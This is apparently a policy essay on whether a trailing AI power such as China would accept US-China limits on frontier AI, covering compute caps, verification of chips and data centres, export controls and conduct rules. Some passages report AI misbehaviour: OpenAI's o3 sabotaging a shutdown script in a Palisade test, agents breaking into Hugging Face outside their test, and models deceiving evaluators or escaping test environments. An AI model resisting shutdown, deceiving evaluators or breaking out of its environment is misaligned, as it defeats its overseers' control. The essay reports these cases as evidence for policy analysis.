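The nearest thing to a second strike in AI may be a threat of sabotage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. A trailing power would then have enough AI once it could reliably disrupt the leader's project. But it would have to notice the project in time, and the leader could keep copies of its models in several places, so a cautious government would probably not stake its security on the threat of sabotage.

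The lack of a sufficient level of AI capability matters more if being ahead in AI helps a country get further ahead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* examines whether recursive self-improvement without human help would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this would speed up growth in AI capabilities.

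By McGuire's figures, hacking ability doubles every four months, so an eight-month lead means a fourfold difference. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month and the lead stayed at eight, the difference would be 256-fold. If Chinese companies then copied fast enough to cut the lead to two months, the difference would fall back to fourfold. The leading power has some control over how fast they copy, because Chinese developers can't distil a model that its maker keeps for internal research.

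A freeze on chips alone would therefore be a bad bargain for a trailing power that expects leads to compound. It would be stuck with fewer chips while each chip became more valuable, so refusal is more likely than in the nuclear case. A limit on self-improvement would make refusal less likely, because it would stop the compounding while the gap was still a matter of months. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* similarly argues that a power likely to fall behind may welcome the warning from monitoring large training runs, but a leader that expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to take part.

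### A danger that does not depend on the ratio

Nuclear weapons endanger their owner mainly through the enemy's response. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm them directly, along with countries that had no frontier AI. A trailing power could therefore gain from a limit whatever ratio it set between the two powers, since the trailing power faces danger from its own models and from the leader's more capable ones.

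Some of the evidence for this danger comes from opponents of AI limits. Dodge and Hochberg cite a May 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in seven. Dodge and Hochberg say that AI is, in layman's terms, developing "a mind of its own", so it is very important to control the spread of the most advanced systems. That is an odd premise for their argument that the United States should move as fast as possible. The test was contrived, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did real damage outside the test they were meant to be taking.

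Chinese authorities have named similar risks. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's latest AI safety framework lists self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is guidance and does not give independent evaluators a legal right to watch that training.

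The two governments have also agreed on some general principles. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the Chinese account of the September summit, which said "AI must be kept under human control", but notes that the agreed dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement. After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

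A shared danger does not by itself give a country a reason to sign a treaty. Suppose, with invented figures, that in any year American developers have a 3 per cent chance of losing control of a model in a way that harms China, and Chinese developers have a 1 per cent chance. An effective limit on both would remove about four percentage points of risk, but American restraint alone would remove three without China having to sign anything. China was in a similar position under New START, which restrained both of its larger rivals for most of 15 years without limiting China.

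The danger of losing control of AI gives China a reason to sign only if the Americans won't slow down without China, and at present they probably won't. Amodei says that American companies can slow only as far as their lead allows, and Trump opposes slowing at all. Loss of control is therefore the strongest reason to expect a different answer from the one China gave in 2020, if Beijing thinks the danger is close. But China's models are seven months behind, so Beijing might reasonably expect the Americans to run into trouble first.

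### Counting chips and capping training runs

Dodge and Hochberg's main technical objection is that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability. One model might do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (Claude wrote most of this part of their article.) They conclude that computing time, model weights and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped.

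Fujimoto and Benz compare verifying limits on AI with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz are right that no comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

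Hardware is easier to check, and Dodge and Hochberg's policy relies on this. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, including "the chips already in the wild", which requires knowing where those chips are. They could reply that export controls still help when some chips get through, whereas a treaty that one side evades puts the side that obeys it at a disadvantage. This is a better objection than the claim that nothing can be counted, but its force depends on how much a cheating country could hide.

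In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the problem into three tasks: tracking new chips, watching known data centres and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the high-bandwidth memory, so a registry could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Tracking China's own chips would also require inspectors in Chinese factories.

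Inspectors at a known data centre could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared training run to see whether the results match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a site. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, cautions that such mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

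Hidden data centres are the weak point in verifying limits on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually spot a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site of 1,000 looks like a hospital or a supermarket from above, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They say that even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out if its owner is trying to hide it. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

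Whether a hidden site could break a limit depends on where the limit is set. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare put a hard cap on the number of operations in a training run: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The times below are rough estimates based on each H100 peaking at 10^15 operations a second and averaging a third of that.

| Cap on a training run | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s to reach it | Time for 100,000 |
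| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 operations | 3.5 days | 8 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 5 weeks | 3.5 days |
| 10^27 operations | 9.5 years | 11 months |

Under a high cap, therefore, only the largest hidden clusters would pose much of a risk, but under a low cap smaller ones would too. The leading power could also hide a cluster in its accounts more easily. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be more than 2 per cent of China's stock, by the rough estimate of 4.2 million given earlier, but well under 1 per cent of America's. The trailing power may therefore have more to fear from cheating.

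### Caps that wear out

A cap on compute becomes less restrictive over time because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, whereas New START's limit of 1,550 warheads meant the same thing in 2026 as in 2011. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so that a run needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year.

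Under the table's assumptions, 3,600 H100s would take about three months to perform 10^25 operations. After two years of threefold progress a year, 400 could train an equally capable model in the same time. After two years of 60-fold progress a year, a single H100 could. At the low estimate, negotiators could lower the cap every year or two and inspectors could look for smaller sites. At the high estimate, the treaty would be useless before its procedures became routine.

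Caps alone are unlikely to slow this algorithmic progress dramatically, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which calculates how many past innovations researchers could still have discovered under various limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, would therefore have the United States and China restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which might be feasible because few people can advance the frontier. He adds that this would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

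The restrictions on research would probably matter more to Beijing than the erosion of the cap. Better algorithms are one of the few ways a country can make up for having fewer chips, and a trailing power that accepted both a chip freeze and a research ban would lose that option too. But a government that dislikes permanent limits might prefer a cap that wears out, because it is a smaller commitment.

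The objection that AI can't be counted and capped is therefore too broad. Governments can already count large concentrations of chips, but they can't yet check what models will do. Any numerical limit would also need frequent revision, and each time, each side would try to work out who the new number favoured.

### What inspectors would learn

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections might have shown whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion, but they also offered opportunities for spying. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors. *Proving the Negative* uses the episode to argue that each government must make a political judgement about how much doubt it can accept.

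AI would make that choice harder. The article uses a comparison by Vaynman and fellow scholar Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or weapons. Data centres fall in between, because they are easy to recognise but one cluster may serve a commercial chatbot, an intelligence agency and a military programme. An inspector trying to confirm the size of a training run might learn how fast a country could mobilise its chips, which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its research.

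China would also worry that declarations and inspections would help the United States enforce its export controls. Declaring its smuggled chips, perhaps a third of the compute inside the country, would show Washington what its export rules had failed to stop, and the list might include serial numbers that could be traced to the dealers. Inspectors at Huawei's factories would learn how many chips work and which foreign parts are holding back production. The Commerce Department could use that information to tighten its controls within weeks, whereas the location of a loaded missile silo is useful mainly in a war.

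Some of the proposed tools would make this worse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspections, video inspections and unannounced requests for users to return particular chips, all to strengthen American export enforcement. It suggests that the same methods could later monitor international AI agreements. This makes technical sense, but Beijing would be unlikely to see a system designed to catch Chinese smugglers as neutral. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces some of China's distrust of Western verification technology to a 2025 dispute over a proposal by American lawmakers to track Nvidia's chips and disable them remotely.

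The leading power has secrets to protect too, especially its training methods, and American companies would resist inspectors who could pass these to Chinese rivals. Techniques such as traffic fingerprints could reduce how much both sides reveal. Coe and Vaynman found that inspections would ideally reveal only whether a state was complying, but *Proving the Negative* calls it conjecture whether anyone can achieve this for AI against a determined state. It also warns that analysts could learn more from harmless-looking reports by combining them with power use, satellite images and hiring records, or by reanalyzing stored reports as their tools improve.

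Exposure therefore makes refusal more likely, probably by more than it did for warheads. It might matter less if China came to rely on chips it had made or bought legally. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites in the START treaties despite deep distrust. However, that monitoring did not risk exposing smuggling, because neither country got its missiles illegally from the other.

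### The leader's hold on supply

The United States could never stop China from making warheads, and Billingslea could only threaten to outspend it. In AI, the United States designs most of the chips that China wants and can refuse to supply them.

Washington used this power again on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a new Commerce Department rule requires a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. Nobody knows yet whether the department will enforce the rule.

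Rhodium Group has projected the gap under two American policies, one that strictly enforces controls on chips and rentals and a transactional one that lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud firms. For each policy, it considers both slow and fast growth in China's own chip production. The last column below is calculated by again giving the trailing power one point for each point taken off the ratio and assuming a freeze at 6 to 1, where Rhodium's strict scenario starts.

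| American policy | Growth of Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030 without a deal | Effect of a freeze on China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict controls | Slow | 17 to 1 | Gains 11 |
| Strict controls | Fast | 5 to 1 | Loses 1 |
| Transactional | Slow | 5 to 1 | Loses 1 |
| Transactional | Fast | 3 to 1 | Loses 3 |

China would want a freeze in only one of the four cases, but there it would gain far more than it could lose in the others. A government that thought the cases equally likely would take the freeze, for an average gain of 1.5 points before counting other drawbacks. One that was confident in its own factories would refuse. Beijing seems closer to the second view. Bessent has complained of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 chips that Washington now allows China to buy. He attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thinks China is probably many years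 behind.

The leader's control of supply also makes it less interested in a treaty. Export controls limit the rival without limiting the United States, so Dodge and Hochberg see no reason for the United States to bargain. They cite estimates that the main chokepoints will lose half their effectiveness within five to ten years. Fist and colleagues, by contrast, want to extend the American lead partly to increase leverage in negotiations.

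A treaty would be unequal while this lasted. If the United States caught China cheating, it could cut off chips and cloud access. China could not do the same if it caught the United States, although Rhodium expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep Washington from enforcing its controls fully. China, as the trailing power, would therefore carry more of the risk that the other side cheats. Supply controls make refusal less likely when they widen the gap, but they also give Beijing reason to treat an American offer as an extension of the controls.

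### Chips earn money

A freeze on warheads saves money, which is one of the oldest arguments for arms control, but a freeze on chips would cost money because companies rent chips out, sell the output of the models that run on them and use them in their own work. In the condition for accepting a limit, a loss of growth would replace the savings from avoiding an arms race. China's argument that development comes first is therefore much stronger here than it would have been in the nuclear talks.

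The size of the loss depends on how the limit is designed. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. A cap on training would let companies keep selling the models they already had. But if inspectors could not tell training from ordinary use, the two countries might have to switch chips off, let each other check that they stayed off, and lose the income from them.

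Chinese companies might lose less than American ones from a limit on frontier models, because they already compete heavily on price. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that in September DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens (the chunks of text a model generates) for its higher-end V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. If nobody could release a better model, American companies would find it harder to justify charging five times as much. A cap on chips would hurt low-price suppliers much more than a limit on models would, because they need to sell in volume.

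Private companies also own most AI hardware, whereas governments own warheads, and Barnett expects these companies to lobby against limits as they grow richer. He expects economies to become more dependent on AI, which would make any limit more expensive the longer governments waited. China could postpone talks on warheads until it had built what it wanted without making a cap more costly to its economy. The same delay in AI would leave both countries with more businesses that depended on growth in computing power.

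## Terms a trailing AI power might accept

The more an economy depends on chips, the more a cap on them would hurt it, so the easiest terms to agree on may be rules that don't limit the number of chips. A cap would need an added incentive to attract China, such as room to grow, a first move by the United States, some form of payment or an early end date.

### Rules on conduct

China and the United States already have one conduct rule for AI, their 2024 agreement that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler propose that working-level experts settle what human control means in practice and that the talks expand to conventional weapons. They ask, for example, what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or when one country's autonomous drone ship collides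 with another's. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua also sees military AI as possible common ground, according to the South China Morning Post.

The United States would give up little, since it already has principles for military AI that 54 other countries support. But that leaves it with little to trade, which may be why China turned down the nuclear pledge when Biden's aides first offered it. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an inspector can't tell how much a drone ship's human supervisor decides. Stokes and Remler concede that Beijing has a poor record on earlier commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity.

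At the December forum, Gong Ke suggested mandatory incident reporting and a shared definition of an AI accident, which would give the two governments' new incident channel a practical use. The definition matters because it would affect which incidents must be reported. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they attacked a company based in New York, so a rule that covered only cross-border harm would not have required Washington to tell Beijing.

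The best-known incidents of 2026 happened at American companies, so early incident reports would probably go mostly from Washington to Beijing. Each would reveal something about what unreleased American models can do. Either government could also keep quiet about an accident that embarrassed it.

A rule on pre-release testing would require each government to examine its own companies' models before the public could use them. Both governments already have part of such a system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a June 2026 executive order that encourages American developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, for classified tests of hacking ability. China's cyberspace regulator requires security assessments from developers of large language models. A month's wait would reduce the American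 lead only slightly, because Chinese companies learn from American models after release and would have to wait too.

The Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in the AI institutions of both countries. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the government's best model testers but no power to stop a release. China's nearest counterpart is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Chinese researchers also argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington can easily take this as a bid for American technology.

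Gao Wen's suggested restriction on systems that can exceed their design or rewrite their goals comes closest to limiting frontier AI. He described it as good regulation, not as an offer to Washington. But such a rule would suit a trailing power because it might slow the automated research that could extend the leader's lead. The leader would be giving up the use of its own models that would advance it fastest.

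Amodei has proposed a similar rule, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait would be easier to enforce than Gao's rule because it starts on a known date, while developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

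Verifying such commitments would still require access to the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls embedded evaluators with employee-like access the key to verification. Neither government is likely to admit evaluators sent by the other, so each would have to trust evaluators its rival had approved.

### A ceiling with room under it

An equal ceiling set above China's present level would let Chinese companies keep growing. The hard caps on training runs that Koopmanschap and Barten compare could work this way, depending on how high they are set. At the chip speed assumed earlier, Colossus 2 would reach a cap of 10^27 operations in about a month and Huawei's largest known data centre in about 14 months. With a cap of 10^25, Colossus 2 would take seven hours and Huawei's data centre four days, so both countries would hit the ceiling almost at once.

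The United States would give up larger training runs but keep its lead in total chips. China can build its own missiles up to a ceiling of 700, but under strict export controls its AI companies might take years to get enough chips to reach a high cap on training. Beijing would probably ask for a promise that the controls would not tighten, which would shift the negotiation from training caps to chip exports.

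### The leader goes first

In 2020, Fu Cong demanded that the United States come down to China's level in warheads. The equivalent in AI would be for American companies to give up a lead of about seven months. Anthropic has taken a much smaller step. It delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and is testing a rule that keeps a new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days. Six weeks is about a fifth of that lead, and smaller research projects continue during the delay. Anthropic's stated reasons are better alignment and stronger protection for its model weights, and the protection would make its models harder for Chinese companies to steal.

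Restraint by one side can sometimes draw a response without a treaty. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. But the two arsenals were roughly comparable, and each president commanded his country's forces, whereas Amodei can only slow down his own company. He acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, which Trump has shown no sign of giving.

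The chip controls attached to the American restraint also put Beijing off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, his September essay raised the idea of a worldwide pause during negotiations, but he thought an agreement unlikely.

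A version more attractive to China would separate the slowdown from the export controls. American companies could announce a wait of, say, three months and extend it only if Chinese developers adopted one too. The United States would risk three months of its lead to find out whether China would respond.

### Chips in exchange for limits

China's diplomats in Geneva in 2024 wanted export controls loosened, so the obvious inducement is to sell China chips if it accepts limits. The United States would give up part of its lead in compute. If American companies hold 70 per cent of a world stock of about 60 million H100-equivalents, selling China three million H200s would cut their lead from roughly 10:1 to about 6:1.

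Such a deal would be hard to balance, because China would keep the chips if it later broke its promise, while the United States could stop selling whenever it liked. Delivering the chips in batches, each conditional on compliance so far, would help. Renting out compute would protect the United States better, because a cloud company can switch off a customer's access within minutes. China would dislike renting for the same reason, and has already objected to American proposals for chips that Washington could disable remotely.

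Few people in Washington want to trade more powerful chips for Chinese limits on open-source models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States should not even contemplate it. Some members of Congress want much tougher chip controls. China may not want the trade either, since its companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips already on offer. According to UA.News' *US, Chinese and Russian leaders announce lower nuclear risks*, Trump said Nvidia came up only briefly in his talks with Xi in Shenzhen, and neither government reported an agreement on technology.

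The United States would give up less by offering China access to models than by offering chips. Chinese institutions could use the strongest American models to find flaws in their own software before hackers did. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and in June the US government barred foreign users from that model and a safer version of it. The government has since lifted the restriction on the safer version.

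### Limits that expire

A freeze is less alarming to a trailing power if it ends soon. In the earlier example of a closing gap, a 5-to-1 lead in chips would fall to 2.2 to 1 after two years without limits, while a two-year freeze would keep it at 5 to 1. A one-year freeze followed by a year of normal growth would leave it at 3.3 to 1, so the trailing power would catch up less than it would with no freeze, but would lose far less ground than under a permanent one.

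No government has proposed a temporary limit on AI with frequent reviews, but arms control has precedents. The SALT I freeze on missile launchers ran for only five years, and the Washington Naval Treaty let any party leave with two years' notice. Frequent reviews would suit AI better than warheads, because better algorithms would let developers do more each year under the same cap on compute. By agreeing to a temporary limit, the United States would give up the chance to make its lead permanent.

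Short-term limits have their own risks. Companies would order chips for delivery the day after the limit lapsed, and governments that expected a race would prepare for it instead of negotiating. The Trump administration used New START's approaching deadline to press for a wider treaty and got neither that nor an extension. When the treaty later expired, no limits remained. A review clause that kept the old limit in force during negotiations would reduce this danger, but the side that preferred the old limit could then stall.

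### McGuire's three routes

McGuire thinks no terms will produce an effective agreement as long as Beijing believes it can catch up and does not fear retaliation for cheating. He sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its chip controls and let China catch up, widen its lead until China wants limits, or wait for a disaster that frightens both governments. He supports widening the lead.

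He rejects loosening because it would gamble American security on China's goodwill. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is more critical of the controls and of the belief behind them, that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. The nuclear record doesn't support the case for loosening, since China kept refusing three-way arms control after the American lead in usable warheads fell by half. But China narrowed that gap itself, and a gap that the United States chose to narrow might have a different political effect, especially if Zhao is right that Beijing objects to signing from a position of inferiority.

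Waiting for a disaster relies on one "terrible enough to change Beijing's calculus", in McGuire's words. His precedent is the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the hotline and partial test ban that followed it did not limit the number of weapons. The Soviet Union then built up its missiles until it had more ICBMs than the United States, and accepted a freeze only ten years after the crisis. A comparable AI crisis might therefore bring stronger conduct rules but also make the trailing power more determined to catch up. Such a crisis might come soon, since Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

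McGuire argues that the United States should widen its lead because China would want limits if it saw a large, growing gap that endangered its security. He thinks China would then accept talks that put "even modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also expects it to comply, because it would fear that superior American models would detect any cheating. He thinks tighter controls could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months, which by his figures would make American models 23 to 64 times better at hacking than Chinese ones, up from four times now.

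The nuclear record counts against this argument. In 2020 the United States had about 12 times as many usable warheads as China, and its negotiator threatened to win an arms race by outspending everyone else. China refused to talk and roughly doubled its stockpile. The Soviet Union had done much the same after 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

McGuire does not discuss these cases, but he would have a good reply. China could tolerate a 12-to-1 disadvantage in warheads because it did not need to match the larger arsenal and could build more without American help. In AI, China depends on American chips, no level of capability is known to be sufficient, and the gap could keep growing. Japan accepted an inferior ratio in 1922 when it faced a race it expected to lose, and McGuire could argue that the United States never put China in that position over nuclear weapons.

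The reply makes the strategy plausible, but much would still have to go right. China would have to conclude that its chip industry could not close the gap, and at present it seems to believe that it can. It might also respond to a growing gap with more smuggling, espionage or sabotage of American data centres. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage, and finds the argument that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States "more asserted than demonstrated".

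The United States would also have to accept limits when it needed them least. Trump already rejects a slowdown while the American lead is about seven months, and a president with a two-year lead might see even less reason to bargain. Amodei wants a large lead so that American companies have "breathing room" to slow down, but they could do that without a treaty. A wider lead might therefore make China more willing to sign while making the United States less willing to offer anything.

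### Talks without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with McGuire about what the dialogue is for. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing and controlling models, without either side giving anything up in return for the other's restraint. They borrow Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment's idea of "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a safety measure because it thinks the measure is worth having anyway. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions as an example, arguing that the governments negotiated its timing and context but not the policy itself.

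The exchange would cover a short list of risks, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and critical infrastructure failures. It would exclude export controls and access to American models, and Washington would not use the talks to press China to abandon open-source models. MacCarthy and Schonander think even the "red lines" favoured by the analyst Paul Triolo, such as those on AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft, are too ambitious for now.

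This avoids most of the reasons China might have to refuse, since it sets no ratio and involves no inspectors. The United States would risk giving away little beyond some knowledge of its testing methods, although techniques for controlling a model can also make it a better product.

But parallel action works only for measures that each country would take alone. A company that shares a better test loses little, while one that delays a model for three months may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. When each government would slow down only if the other did, exchanging best practices would not slow either one. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and release restrictions might come later, once the talks had built some trust.

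Even for the modest version, MacCarthy and Schonander want Washington to send technical experts and an official of the same rank as China's representative. They mention a rumour that China may send Cai Qi, a senior Communist Party leader close to Xi. The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and produce several narrow measures instead of a single treaty. It thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants other countries or groups to acquire such weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander also list cyberattacks, but the Asia Society considers that subject particularly sensitive after Chinese operations against American infrastructure.
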